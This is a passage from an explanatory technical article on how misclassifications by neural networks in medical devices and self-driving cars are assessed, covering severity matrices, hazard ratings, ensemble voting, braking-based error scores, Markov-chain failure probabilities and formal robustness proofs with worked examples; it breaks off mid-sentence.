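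Three groups of patients had thousands of false alarms but no needless shocks, so the complete system performed far better than its detector. But Dang and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found about two cases of inappropriate treatment per 100 patients over three months, and they warn that a needless shock can itself set off a dangerous rhythm or stop the heart.

Preventing such shocks often depended on the patients. In Berlin they ended 61% of the false alarms by hand, pressing the button an average of 1.9 times per alarm. Repeatedly stopping alarms often made their hearts race from stress. Because heart rate is one of the two things the detector measures, an alarm that frightens the patient could in principle help prolong itself.

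### When patients take the device off

If false alarms persuade a patient to stop wearing the vest, its sensitivity falls to zero. An error that seemed merely annoying then leads to missed detections, which can be fatal.

This happened at least once in Berlin, where one patient stopped wearing the vest because of frequent artefact alarms and later died of sudden cardiac death. Nobody can know whether the vest would have saved him. Ten of the 134 patients stopped early. Dang and colleagues attribute two of these decisions to false alarms, and list discomfort and the fear of being mistaken for an assassin among the other reasons. Another patient died after taking the vest off to shower, so false alarms are not the only cause of gaps in protection.

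It is less clear whether false alarms make patients in general wear the vest less. The Berlin patients wore it for 20.2 hours a day on average, and those who wore it longer had slightly more false alarms (correlation 0.247). In the Swiss registry, patients with three or more alarms a month wore it for 20.8 hours a day and the others for 20.7. Patients with at least one alarm a day were not significantly more likely to stop wearing it because of discomfort.

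These averages are weak evidence against the idea that false alarms drive away large numbers of patients. Alarms may discourage patients from wearing the vest, but longer wear also gives it more time to sound an alarm, and these two effects can hide each other. Kovacs and colleagues suggest another explanation, that patients with many alarms receive more attention from the manufacturer's support staff and their doctors, which encourages them to continue. The most plausible reading is that most patients tolerate false alarms but a few do not, and those few matter because the vest is meant to prevent rare deaths.

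In VEST, the only randomised trial of the device, it did not significantly reduce deaths from arrhythmia among people with weakened hearts after a heart attack. Dang and colleagues report that participants wore the device for a median of only 18 hours a day and that many stopped early. A later analysis of those who followed the instructions suggested that not wearing the device had weakened its effect. This analysis is weaker evidence than the trial's main result because people who follow instructions may differ from others in many ways.

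### Insulin controllers that copy an existing algorithm

An insulin controller also acts on the body, but every few minutes and usually without the wearer's confirmation. Researchers at the University of Virginia have tested controllers in which a neural network calculates the dose. The network is a decision component, since it receives a glucose reading and does not have to recognise anything in an image or heart trace.

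The researchers ran their existing insulin-dosing algorithm, which used model predictive control, in simulation for about 4.5 million patient-days and trained the network to give the same dose from the same inputs. In Consultant360's *Adding AI Technology to Artificial Pancreas Improves Device Efficiency*, the lead investigator, Boris Kovatchev, explains that the network did not learn during the trial, although he hopes that later versions will adapt to each wearer. The immediate benefit was that the network took 1.4 milliseconds per dose instead of 8.3, because it only multiplies and adds, while the original algorithm has to search for its answer. That makes the network easier to run on the small processor inside a pump.

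Fifteen adults with type 1 diabetes used both controllers in random order, each for 20 hours at a hotel. According to the protocol, *Adaptive Motif-Based Control (AMBC)* (2023), the trial tested safety and feasibility, and both controllers were still investigational. The University of Virginia's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds* (2024) gives the main result as 86% of the time in the target glucose range with the network and 87% with the original. According to the insulin review, participants' glucose was below 70 mg/dL, the usual threshold for low glucose, 1.88% and 1.79% of the time, respectively.

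When both algorithms ran at once on identical inputs, their doses differed by 0.031 units an hour on average, or about 3% for an adult who needs one unit an hour between meals. This comparison is more informative than the glucose results, because glucose over 20 hours also depends on food, sleep, exercise and luck. However, the average would hardly change if the network agreed with the original algorithm almost perfectly for weeks and then gave one badly wrong dose.

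The second trial used AIDANET, a controller meant to work without meal announcements, with its network cut from about 3,500 kilobytes to 11. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Safety and Feasibility Testing of a Smaller Network Version of AIDANET (MiniNET)* describes about 36 hours in a hotel followed by a week at home with remote monitoring. Six adults took part, and each also spent a week on their usual treatment, a commercial system to which they announced their meals. *Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (2025) reports these averages:

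| | Usual care | AIDANET |
|---|---|---|
| Mean glucose (mg/dL) | 168.0 | 161.3 |
| Time from 70 to 180 mg/dL | 63.3% | 66.4% |
| Time below 70 mg/dL | 0.9% | 1.6% |

The extra time below 70 mg/dL comes to about ten minutes a day. The trial had six people, and the differences between them were as large as the averages, so this could easily be chance. The trial also provides weaker evidence about the network than the hotel study does, because usual care involved different commercial algorithms and AIDANET was a different complete system. Any difference in glucose could come from the dosing strategy that the network copied. A separate dose-by-dose comparison found close agreement, which is the evidence that the small network copied that strategy well.

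The participants also tried two ways of announcing meals for one day each. Their glucose was in range 57.1% of the time when they counted carbohydrates and 70.5% of the time with a simplified mealtime dose. The lower figure for counting is unexpected, because counting gives the controller more precise information about food. The investigators suggest cautious insulin settings and uncontrolled diets as possible reasons. Six person-days per method are too few to rank the two methods.

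### Missed meals and false glucose readings

A controller that closely copies a sound algorithm can still harm the wearer if its inputs are wrong. The most common error is a meal missing from the controller's data. In a simulation described in *Toward Trustworthy Diabetes Technologies*, a meal with 75 grams of carbohydrate required about 6 units of insulin. A controller that misses the meal gives none of this insulin in advance. It responds only as glucose rises, so the insulin arrives late.

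Mosquera-Lopez and colleagues allowed for the delay in their neural meal detector. It reduced the recommended dose by 1% for every minute since the estimated start of the meal:

recommended dose = (1 − minutes since meal / 100) × estimated carbohydrate / carbohydrate covered by one unit.

For a 30-gram meal eaten 25 minutes earlier by a wearer who needs one unit per 10 grams, the formula gives 0.75 × 30 / 10, or 2.25 units. In the trial's comparison arm, a conventional controller received no meal information, so the results show roughly how a missed meal affects glucose. Four hours after eating, median glucose was 191 mg/dL in that arm and 148.5 mg/dL with the detector. A trial summarised in *Artificial Intelligence in Type 1 Diabetes Management* found a similar pattern. Participants spent 25.0% of the four hours after lunch in range with a controller alone and 40.9% when it had automatic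 meal detection, though this difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.07).

Failing to detect a meal need not be serious if the rest of the controller is good enough. *Fully closed-loop systems* reports a camp study of an open-source system in 16 adolescents, who spent between 79.9% and 83.3% of the time in range whether or not they announced their meals. The study was small, covered three-day periods and involved a different population, but it suggests that a conventional controller can cope with quite a lot of missing information. People also make mistakes when they enter meals. Mosquera-Lopez and colleagues cite a study in which people overestimated 49% of small meals and underestimated 64% of large ones. A meal detector therefore has to improve on human estimates to be useful.

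A false meal detection is more urgent because it leads to insulin with no food to match. If the detector wrongly reported that the same wearer had eaten a 50-gram meal 25 minutes earlier, the formula would recommend 3.75 units. For someone whose glucose falls by 40 mg/dL per unit, that dose would in theory lower it by 150 mg/dL. The controller could stop giving insulin and the wearer could eat sugar, but both depend on detecting the problem in time. Participants in the trial had to confirm each dose and could refuse it, but a fully automatic system would remove that check.

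Correct detection does not guarantee a safe dose either. In one case, the system proposed insulin for a meal when a participant's glucose was 200 mg/dL and rising, and the participant's glucose later fell below 70 mg/dL. The system had detected the meal correctly, but the amount or timing of the insulin was apparently wrong. A confusion matrix would still count this case as a success.

A false glucose reading affects the dose more directly. Suppose the sensor reads 180 mg/dL when the true value is 100 and the controller is aiming for 110. With the same sensitivity to insulin, a simple correction would be (180 − 110) / 40, or 1.75 units, which would lower the wearer's glucose towards 30 mg/dL, which is dangerously low. If the reading is too low, the controller withholds insulin that the wearer needs, and glucose climbs. Real controllers use the recent history of readings and limit their doses,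 so a single false reading should do less damage than this arithmetic suggests, but a sensor that stays wrong for an hour is harder to guard against.

A network that faithfully copies the original algorithm will respond to a false reading in the same way, since both calculate from the same number. A network can also diverge from the original on inputs unlike its training data, such as those a failing sensor can produce. Either trial could miss the resulting harm, because time in range is also calculated from the glucose sensor's readings. If the sensor reads 120 when the true value is 60, the controller acts on the wrong value and the trial counts the reading as in range.

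The two trials can rule out gross failures, such as a controller that regularly causes severe hypoglycaemia (glucose so low that the person needs someone else's help), but not rare ones. People used the network for about 12 person-days in the hotel sessions and 42 in the home trial. With no serious events in 42 person-days, the upper 95% confidence limit on the true rate is one event every two weeks, yet a controller that caused even one severe episode per wearer per year would be a cause for concern. A conference abstract, *AI-Based Fully Closed Loop (FCL) Achieves Improved Glycemia vs. Hybrid Closed Loop*, describes a later, larger trial of AIDANET in 34 adults and adolescents at three sites, and PlainTrial's *AIDANET At Home Study* lists another that began in September 2025 with a target of 40 participants.

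## Ranking misclassifications by their consequences

Engineers cannot learn which rare errors are the most dangerous from a trial of a few dozen person-days or from a fleet's handful of incidents. They have to work that out in advance so that they can focus testing and redesign on those errors. They can rate whole hazards on a short scale, score every possible confusion between two classes, or calculate what a particular car would have to do if an error occurred at a particular moment.

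### Rating hazards

ISO 26262 prescribes a hazard analysis and risk assessment. Engineers list the hazards that a malfunction could create in different driving situations and rate each one for severity, exposure and controllability. Severity runs from S1, for light or moderate injuries, to S3, for life-threatening injuries. Exposure runs from E1 to E4 and describes how often a car is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous. Controllability runs from C1, where the people involved could easily avoid the harm, to C3, where they would find it difficult or impossible.

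A table in the standard assigns each combination of ratings a safety integrity level from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous development. The level is D if the three numbers add up to 10, C for 9, B for 8 and A for 7. Lower totals require only ordinary quality management. A car that fails to see pedestrians in city traffic would get S3, E4 and C3, and therefore level D. If an attentive driver could normally brake in time, controllability would be C2 and the level would drop to C.

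That lower level is justified only if the driver is attentive, and the operator in Tempe was not. In a driverless taxi nobody can take over, although a pedestrian may still jump out of the way, so controllability is much less useful for distinguishing between hazards.

The ratings also leave out how often the network makes mistakes, because exposure measures only how common the situation is. The procedure assumes that the malfunction happens, and the resulting level determines how hard engineers must work to make it rare.

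In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) applied the procedure to camera-based perception. They worked out how each of five known weaknesses of neural networks could affect self-driving cars, including those in which a driver must take over on request.

| Weakness | Hazard | Safety goal |
|---|---|---|
| Poor generalisation | The car misses an object in unfamiliar conditions and hits it | Detect objects reliably in diverse and unseen conditions |
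| Inefficiency | The car recognises an object too late to brake or steer | Deliver results within safety-critical deadlines |
| Lack of explanation | Developers cannot find a fault, which stays hidden in operation | Monitor and trace perception failures |
| Implausible outputs | The car swerves or brakes for something that cannot be there | Check outputs for plausibility |
| Lack of robustness | An input crafted by an attacker causes a crash | Withstand deliberate manipulation |

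They gave implausible outputs a controllability of C2, because a driver might regain control, and gave C3 to slow outputs, hidden faults and crafted inputs. Without a driver, implausible outputs would presumably also be C3, which would raise their integrity level by one step.

Pavlitska and colleagues then repeated the assessment for deliberate attacks, replacing the three ratings with an attack's impact and feasibility. They gave a high risk rating to a sticker that makes the network mistake a vehicle for empty road, because the impact is high and the attacker only needs to get near the vehicle. The order of the weaknesses also changed. They consider implausible outputs a relatively small safety problem but a larger security problem, because an attacker could produce them on purpose.

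The three researchers acknowledge that they based the ratings on their own judgement, not on incident data or a wider panel of experts. Some of the safety goals are also more practical than others. An engineer can build a check that rejects a pedestrian floating in mid-air, but "detect objects reliably in unseen conditions" mostly restates the problem, which is hard because nobody can write down what a pedestrian looks like. Hazard analysis helps engineers identify the failures that matter, but it gives them little help in choosing between two networks that both sometimes fail.

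### Severity matrices and expected risk

To compare two classifiers, engineers need a score for each individual confusion. A severity matrix has the same rows and columns as a confusion matrix, but each cell holds a number for how bad it would be to mistake one class for another. Combining the two gives the expected risk per input:

risk = Σ (frequency of class i) × (probability that the network labels i as j) × (severity of labelling i as j),

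where the sum covers all pairs of different classes i and j.

Suppose two classifiers each misread 200 of 10,000 traffic signs. The first makes 10 severe errors, such as reading a 20 limit as a 70 limit, and the second makes 100.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98% | 98% |
| Severe errors | 10 | 100 |
| Other errors | 190 | 100 |
| Risk if severe errors score 1 and others 0 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
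| Risk if severe errors score 10 and others 1 | 0.029 | 0.11 |

A and B are equally accurate, but B's risk is ten times A's if the other errors are harmless, and about four times A's if they do a little harm. A has the lower risk in both cases, but the size of its advantage depends on the harm values chosen for the errors.

The risk estimate also depends on class frequencies, which usually come from the test set. If 20 km/h signs make up 1% of the test images but 10% of the signs on a taxi's route past several schools, the risk from misreading them on that route is ten times the estimate from the test set. Engineers can correct for this by using the route's frequencies in the formula, if they know them. They can also use a severity matrix in formal verification, where a proof can permit harmless confusions and rule out only the severe ones.

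Filling in the matrix need not take long. In *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021) sorted the classes in traffic-camera images into vulnerable road users, other road users and background. They gave an error a severity of about 1 if it moved an object into a less vulnerable group, such as when the network labelled a pedestrian as a car, and about 0 otherwise. They then flipped bits in the computer's memory to simulate hardware faults.

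The type of fault affected the severity of the errors as well as their number. Faults in the network's stored parameters mostly shifted its answers towards "car", which is usually harmless under this rule, and at most about 41% of the resulting errors were critical. Faults in its intermediate results tended to shift answers towards "background", which is always critical, and up to 78% of the resulting errors were critical.

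The rule is easy to apply, but it considers only the classes, and the severity of a confusion depends on what the rest of the software does with the label. The rule scores a false pedestrian as harmless because the car would only be more cautious, yet Uber delayed braking for a second because it feared violent braking for false alarms. The rule would presumably also score a pedestrian labelled as a cyclist as harmless, since both are vulnerable. In Tempe, that label led the software to predict that the woman would travel along the next lane instead of crossing into the car's path.

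### Voting among traffic-sign networks

Gao, Wen and Machida (2025), in *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, used a severity matrix to measure and reduce risk. They started from failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways a component can fail and score each one. They listed eight failure modes, including a blocked camera and a late output, but analysed only the confusion of one sign with another.

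They gave every pair of signs a severity level of 0 (no safety risk), 1 (minor effects, unlikely to cause an accident) or 2 (a possible serious accident). For calculating risk, the levels count as 0, 1 and 10 points. For five of the signs in GTSRB, a public set of German traffic signs in 43 classes, they chose these levels:

| Level | Confusions |
|---|---|
| 2 | Mixing up a 60 limit and a 120 limit, or either limit and a stop sign |
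| 1 | Mixing up either limit and a danger warning; reading either limit as "go right" |
| 0 | Mixing up a stop sign and a danger warning; reading either of these as "go right"; reading "go right" as any of the other four |

They trained three image classifiers, AlexNet, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0, on the same signs. They then weighted each network's vote in inverse proportion to its risk on half of the 12,630 test images. The weights were 0.573 for EfficientNetB0, 0.301 for VGG16 and 0.126 for AlexNet. They used the other 6,315 images to compare several ways of voting.

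In majority voting, each network names one class, and a class with at least two votes wins. When all three disagreed, the system used AlexNet's answer, an odd choice because AlexNet was the least accurate. In weighted hard voting, each network still names one class, but its vote counts according to its weight. EfficientNetB0 held more than half the total weight, so its answer always won.

Soft voting adds up the probabilities that the networks assign to each class, with or without weights, and picks the class with the highest total. Suppose EfficientNetB0 assigns 55% to a 70 limit and 45% to a 20 limit, while both other networks assign 95% to the 20 limit and 5% to the 70 limit. If EfficientNetB0 has a weight of 0.573 and the other two have a combined weight of 0.427, the total for the 20 limit is 0.573 × 0.45 + 0.427 × 0.95, or about 0.66, against 0.34 for the 70 limit. The weaker networks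 can therefore outvote the strongest one when its confidence is low.

Gao and colleagues later divided the test images into two new halves and repeated the comparison. They set the weights for one version of soft voting by giving GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, the confusion and severity matrices and asking it for suitable values.

| System | Accuracy | Severe errors | Minor errors | Severe, second split | Minor, second split |
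|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 94.17% | 45 | 155 | 33 | 154 |
| VGG16 | 97.37% | 20 | 62 | 20 | 72 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 98.13% | 17 | 27 | 16 | 25 |
| Majority vote | 97.88% | 17 | 56 | 16 | 60 |
| Weighted hard vote | 97.13% | 16 | 27 | 16 | 25 |
| Soft vote, equal weights | 98.32% | 14 | 47 | 15 | 52 |
| Soft vote, GPT-4o's weights | 98.50% | 13 | 42 | 14 | 45 |
| Soft vote, risk-based weights | 98.40% | 11 | 24 | 14 | 28 |

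The weighted hard vote should match EfficientNetB0 exactly. It does on the second split, so the small differences on the first are probably errors in the published figures.

Soft voting with risk-based weights did best on the first split, with 11 severe errors against 17 for the best single network. On the second split the improvement shrank to 14 against 16, and voting added three minor errors. Differences of two to six images could be largely due to chance, and the two splits draw on the same pool of images, so they are not independent tests. There is reasonable evidence of some reduction in risk, but its size is uncertain.

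The last two rows come from a real experiment in which choosing the more accurate system would have meant choosing the riskier one, according to this matrix. On the first split, GPT-4o's weights led to about 95 errors worth 172 severity points, while the risk-based weights led to about 101 errors worth 134 points.

Voting helped more when the researchers altered the images slightly to cause errors, using an attack that refines its changes over ten steps. At the weaker of two attack strengths, EfficientNetB0 classified 55% of the German signs correctly and made 118 severe errors. Soft voting with risk-based weights classified 62% correctly and made 48 severe errors. Majority voting made 338, far more than EfficientNetB0 alone, because the two weaker networks could outvote it. Even the best system misclassified more than a third of the signs, so voting did not make the system usable under such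 an attack. On a second dataset (ArTS), VGG16 and EfficientNetB0 each made no severe errors on unaltered images, so voting could not reduce the number.

### Who sets the severities

The researchers set the severities themselves, and some of their choices are debatable. They judged that misreading a stop sign as a danger warning poses no safety risk, although a car that slows down for a danger sign may still drive through a junction where it should have stopped. In their matrix for ArTS, reading a stop sign as an instruction to go straight on or turn right is a level 1 error, but for the German signs, reading "stop" as "go right" is level 0. They also give the same severity to misreading a speed limit of 60 as 120 and 120 as 60, though it isn't obvious that speeding and obstructing faster traffic are equally dangerous.

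The ranking also depends on counting a severe error as 10 points. On the first split, EfficientNetB0 alone scored 17 × 10 + 27, or 197 points, and soft voting with equal weights scored 14 × 10 + 47, or 187, so voting looks safer. If a severe error were worth 5 points, the totals would be 112 and 117, and the single network would look safer. The order changes at about 6.7 points. Soft voting with risk-based weights ranks first on this split however many points a severe error is worth, because it made fewer severe errors and fewer minor ones than any other system in the table.

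Developers can learn a lot by calculating the severity score at which they would choose a different network. If one network is better at every reasonable score, they don't need to agree on an exact one. If the ranking changes within the reasonable range, the choice depends on a value judgement, and it is better to ask doctors, patients, road-safety experts or regulators than to leave it to a programmer by default.

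A medical example shows how many different errors one severity level can include. In *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction*, Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates (2026) used a network to sort photographs of skin lesions into seven diagnoses, four benign and three malignant. They counted confusions within the benign or malignant group as tolerable and confusions between the groups as dangerous. A second model used the network's class probabilities to predict whether its diagnosis was wrong. If it predicted an error, a third model predicted whether that error was dangerous. If so, the system switched to the most probable diagnosis in the other group.

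On 1,512 test images, this reduced dangerous errors by 34.1% and raised the accuracy of the exact diagnosis from 79.2% to 83.5%, although the breakdown is less reassuring.

| Dangerous error | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Benign lesion called malignant | 153 | 75 |
| Malignant lesion called benign | 67 | 70 |
| Total | 220 | 145 |

The whole improvement came from removing 78 false alarms, and the correction also added three missed cancers. False alarms cause worry and needless biopsies, but a missed melanoma can kill. The correction therefore raises the expected risk if a missed cancer is more than 26 times as bad as a false alarm. The three extra misses could easily be chance, but the results give no sign that the system caught more cancers. The same method did better on images of prostate tissue, where it reduced missed cancers from 136 to 115. A severity matrix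 needs separate scores for misses and false alarms, as it would for a wearable defibrillator that can either miss a deadly rhythm or sound an alarm for a harmless one.

### Measuring the braking and steering an error demands

Even a well-chosen severity matrix gives a missed car the same score whether it is 10 or 80 metres ahead. Kaul and colleagues replaced fixed scores with calculations based on speed and distance.

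Their calculation for a missed object gives the braking needed to avoid a collision. When the object moves at a constant speed, it reduces to

braking = (closing speed)² / (2 × (distance − closing speed × reaction time)).

A car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards a stationary vehicle that its detector has missed. At 40 metres, it would cover 4.5 metres during the 0.3-second reaction time, then need to brake at 225 / (2 × 35.5), or 3.2 m/s², to stop in the remaining 35.5 metres. One second later, at 25 metres, it would need 5.5 m/s². The score for the miss is the highest deceleration needed while the error lasts. The researchers call scores below 2 m/s² safe and scores of 4 m/s² or more critical, and they cap the score at 10 m/s², roughly the limit of a car's brakes.

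A false detection causes needless slowing instead. The same formula gives the braking that the car would apply for a phantom object, and multiplying the average braking by the phantom's duration gives the speed the car would lose. In one recording, a phantom about 20 metres ahead lasted 19 seconds. The calculated braking never exceeded 1.6 m/s², but the car would have lost 7.2 m/s (about 26 km/h), which is above the 2.5 m/s threshold for a critical false detection.

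Ranking detectors by their number of false detections can give the wrong order. On nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings, one detector produced 36,239 phantom cars and another produced 40,172. The first detector's phantoms lasted longer or required harder braking, and in total they caused about 50% more needless slowing. On a second dataset, Argoverse 2, the detector with fewer phantoms also caused less slowing.

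The third measure is the sideways acceleration needed to steer round an object. If two cars are each 1.8 metres wide and the safety margin is half a metre, a car heading straight for the other must move 2.3 metres sideways. Doing so in 2.7 seconds takes 2 × 2.3 / 2.7², or about 0.6 m/s², which is a gentle manoeuvre. In one scene, a detector missed a vehicle in the car's own lane. Braking to avoid it would have taken the full 10 m/s², but steering round it would have taken only about 0.5 m/s². The calculation does not account for whether the next lane is free, so a low steering score does not prove that the car could steer to safety.

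Their finding that 65% to 93% of errors fell below the thresholds depends heavily on a preliminary test for which objects could collide with the car. The researchers' main test allows both vehicles to speed up, brake or swerve moderately over the next five seconds, and it ignores lanes and kerbs. About 90% of the missed cars with critical braking scores on nuScenes were outside the vehicle's path, half of them more than 20 metres to the side. A stricter test, which assumes that both vehicles carry on as they are, cut the number of critical misses from 2,946 to 47, though it can overlook collisions that begin with a change of direction. Many of the errors above the thresholds were therefore probably harmless.

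Errors that score below the thresholds can still be dangerous, because the detector's output doesn't affect the recorded driving. During the 16-second miss of a vehicle in the car's own lane, the braking score peaked at 2.4 m/s², well below critical. Both vehicles in the recording slowed down and stopped. A car relying on the faulty detector might have kept going, and the braking it needed would then have kept rising. At the other extreme, one phantom was scored as causing 200 m/s (720 km/h) of needless slowing, which is impossible for a road car.

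It is therefore sensible to use the scores only for screening, as Kaul and colleagues recommend, not for certifying that a car is safe. A team with 40,000 false detections cannot examine them all, so a list that puts the long-lasting ones near the top is useful even if many entries are harmless.

What the car does also depends on its decision component. Pham Cong and Luong (2026), in *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, fed a simple braking controller the outputs of a detector run at low and high resolution. The controller looks for objects in a corridor 2.4 metres wide, then keeps its speed, slows down or brakes hard. The higher resolution changed the quality of the braking decision in only 273 of 3,376 nuScenes frames. Across several datasets, controllers and planners, 34% to 62% of the changes caused by higher resolution were for the worse.

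In one such frame, the low-resolution detector missed a bus that was outside the car's path. The high-resolution detector found the bus, but the system misjudged its position from the image as being in the path, so the car braked hard unnecessarily. The extra detection would improve recall but make the driving worse. The experiment evaluated single decisions against a fixed scene and did not test the next few seconds, when a car might recover from a bad decision or compound it.

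### From a confusion matrix to the probability of failure

Badithela and colleagues combine a confusion matrix with a controller to form a Markov chain, so that the analysis includes both the decision component and the passage of time. A Markov chain is a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from one to the next, which depend only on the current state. In their example, a car that must stop beside a pedestrian has a 67% chance of success at the lowest speed and a 9% chance at speed 10.

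As a smaller example of the method, suppose a car approaches a pedestrian and has time for three looks with its camera. At each look, the network reports "pedestrian" with probability 90% and "nothing" with probability 10%. The car stops as soon as the network reports a pedestrian, and hits the pedestrian if all three reports are "nothing".

1. List the states the car can be in. Here these are three, two or one looks left, stopped, and collision.
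2. For each state and each possible label, find out what the controller would do and which state comes next.
3. Take the probability of each label from the confusion matrix, using the entries for the true class, and attach it to that move. If two labels lead to the same next state, add their probabilities.
4. Write down the safety rule, here "never reach the collision state", and add up the probabilities of all the paths that break it.

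| State | If the label is "pedestrian" (90%) | If the label is "nothing" (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Three looks left | Stopped | Two looks left |
| Two looks left | Stopped | One look left |
| One look left | Stopped | Collision |

Only one path breaks the rule, the one with three misses in a row. The perception component misses 10% of the time, so the car fails in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of approaches.

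Badithela and colleagues define a state as the car's speed and its position on a road of 65 cells. They write the rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events, and use a program called a model checker to do the calculations. Such programs can handle chains with billions of states. The analysis assumes that the pedestrian is stationary and that the controller treats every label as correct, so it does not yet cover a person who steps into the road or software that waits for confirmation before acting.

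The chain also gives the probability of a needless stop. A car limited to the lowest speed is the most likely to stop for a pedestrian, but also the most likely to stop beside some other object, with a probability of 2/15, or 13%. When the researchers adjusted the classifier to miss fewer pedestrians but report more false ones, the car stopped more reliably for pedestrians but also stopped needlessly more often. No setting was best for both rules. Designers still have to decide how much worse it is to miss a pedestrian than to stop needlessly in the road, but they can now judge severity by what happens to people rather than by a pair of labels.

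These results assume that each look is an independent draw from the confusion matrix. But if the network misses a pedestrian because of a dark coat against a dark wall, the second and third looks will show the same coat and wall, so it may miss the pedestrian again. If an error always persists, the car fails whenever the first look fails, which is 10% of the time, or a hundred times the rate in the first calculation. If a miss is followed by another miss half the time, the probability of failure is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 2.5%.

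A Markov chain can represent persistent errors if its states also record whether the previous classification was a miss, but the probabilities this requires are hard to obtain. A confusion matrix gives the overall frequency of misses but not how often one miss follows another. Testers would have to measure that on continuous recordings, preferably under the conditions that cause errors to persist.

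The phantom that lasted 19 seconds appeared in 39 consecutive frames. Even with a very poor detector that had an independent 50% chance of showing the phantom in each frame, the probability of it appearing in all 39 would be about one in 550 billion.

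## Proving what a network will and will not misclassify

A test score is an average over the inputs tested. Formal verification aims for a stronger result, a mathematical proof that a network makes no error of a specified kind on any input in a specified set, even if the set is infinite. The proof treats the trained network as a long formula, so it does not require understanding why the network gives its answers.

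### Local robustness

Most proofs about classifiers concern local robustness, the property that no input within a stated distance of a given input changes the predicted class. Suppose a network computes a score f_j(x) for each class j, and class c has the highest score for the input x⁰. The network is locally robust at x⁰ for the distance ε if

f_c(x) > f_j(x) for every other class j and every x in which no number differs from its value in x⁰ by more than ε.

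In a camera image, the numbers are pixel brightnesses, which researchers usually scale between 0 and 1. A typical ε is 2/255, or two of the 255 steps between black and full brightness, a change people can hardly see. The difference f_c(x) − f_j(x) is the margin over class j. Proving local robustness requires showing that every margin stays above zero.

The definition of robustness refers to the predicted class, which may be wrong. A network that labels a pedestrian a lamp post can be robust at that image, which only means that it would repeat the mistake on similar images. Researchers therefore also report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly and at which it is proven robust.

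### A network small enough to check by hand

Suppose a network has two inputs and two classes, and its margin is

m = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5) − 0.5 × ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + 0.2,

where ReLU(z) equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Real networks repeat this pattern of weighted sums and ReLUs thousands or millions of times. At the input (0.5, 0.3), the margin is 0.3 − 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.4. Can it fall to zero if both inputs vary a little?

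Bound propagation addresses this by passing ranges of values through the network instead of single numbers. The simplest version, interval bounds, keeps only the lowest and highest possible values at each step.

| | Each input varies by 0.1 | Each input varies by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| x₂ | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5) | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.7 |
| ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | 0 to 0.4 | 0 to 0.6 |
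| Lower bound on m | 0.1 − 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.1 | 0 − 0.3 + 0.2 = −0.1 |

For a variation of 0.1, the margin is at least 0.1, which proves robustness. For 0.2, the check is inconclusive because the lower bound on the margin is −0.1. This bound combines the smallest possible sum, which requires x₁ = 0.3, with the largest possible difference, which requires x₁ = 0.7. No input can satisfy both, so the true minimum may well be higher.

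Exact solving finds the true minimum. It treats each ReLU as either on, passing its input through, or off, returning 0. With both ReLUs fixed as on or off, m is a linear formula, and standard methods can find its smallest value over the inputs in that case.

| x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 | x₁ − x₂ | Formula for m | Smallest m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.3 | 0.05 |
| Positive | Negative | x₁ + x₂ − 0.3 | 0.3 |
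| Negative | Positive | 0.2 − 0.5(x₁ − x₂) | 0.05 |
| Negative | Negative | 0.2 | No such input |

The true minimum is 0.05, at x₁ = 0.4 and x₂ = 0.1, so the network is robust for a variation of 0.2 after all. But every extra ReLU doubles the number of cases, so a network with 300 ReLUs has 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Good solvers rule out most of these without checking each one, but no known method is fast on every network.

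Branch and bound joins the two approaches. It computes cheap bounds first and splits the problem into cases only where the bounds are inconclusive. In the example, halving the range of x₁ gives a lower bound of exactly 0 in both halves, which is not quite a proof. If we keep halving wherever the bound is not yet positive, we end up with five strips:

| Range of x₁ | Lower bound on m |
|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.05 |
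| 0.4 to 0.45 | 0.025 |
| 0.45 to 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.1 |

Every permitted input lies in one of the strips, so the proof is complete, and it uses only interval arithmetic. A tool can also split on whether a ReLU is on or off, which is usually the better choice for an image with thousands of inputs.

Better bounds reduce the need for splitting. Interval bounds ignore the fact that both ReLUs depend on the same x₁, whereas linear bounds preserve this dependence by replacing each ReLU with a straight line. When the inputs vary by 0.2, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) is at most 0.75 × (x₁ − x₂ + 0.2), and ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5) is at least 0.375 × (x₁ + x₂ − 0.5). If we substitute both lines into the formula for m, x₁ cancels out and leaves m ≥ 0.75x₂ − 0.0625. Since x₂ is at least 0.1, the margin is at least 0.0125, and the proof needs no splitting into cases. We could have chosen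 a slope other than 0.375. A slope of 1 is also valid, but it gives a bound of −0.05, which is too weak to prove that the margin is positive, so the best tools search for good slopes automatically.

If the inputs vary by 0.3, no method can produce a proof, because the input (0.5, 0) has a margin of −0.05 and is a counterexample. A verification tool can produce a proof or a counterexample, or run out of time without finding either.

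### Noise tolerance, bias and sensitivity

A yes-or-no result for a single value of ε gives an engineer little idea of how close a network is to failing. Noise tolerance, the largest disturbance at which the network still gives the true label, is more useful. For the hand-worked network, the limit is 0.25, where the margin first reaches zero.

Naseer, Minhas and colleagues (2019), in *FANNet*, measured it for a network that tells two types of leukaemia apart from five genetic measurements. The network has one hidden layer of 20 units. It learned from 38 samples and classified 94.12% of another 34 correctly, which is 32 of them. The method uses a model checker, a program that searches all the states a system can be in:

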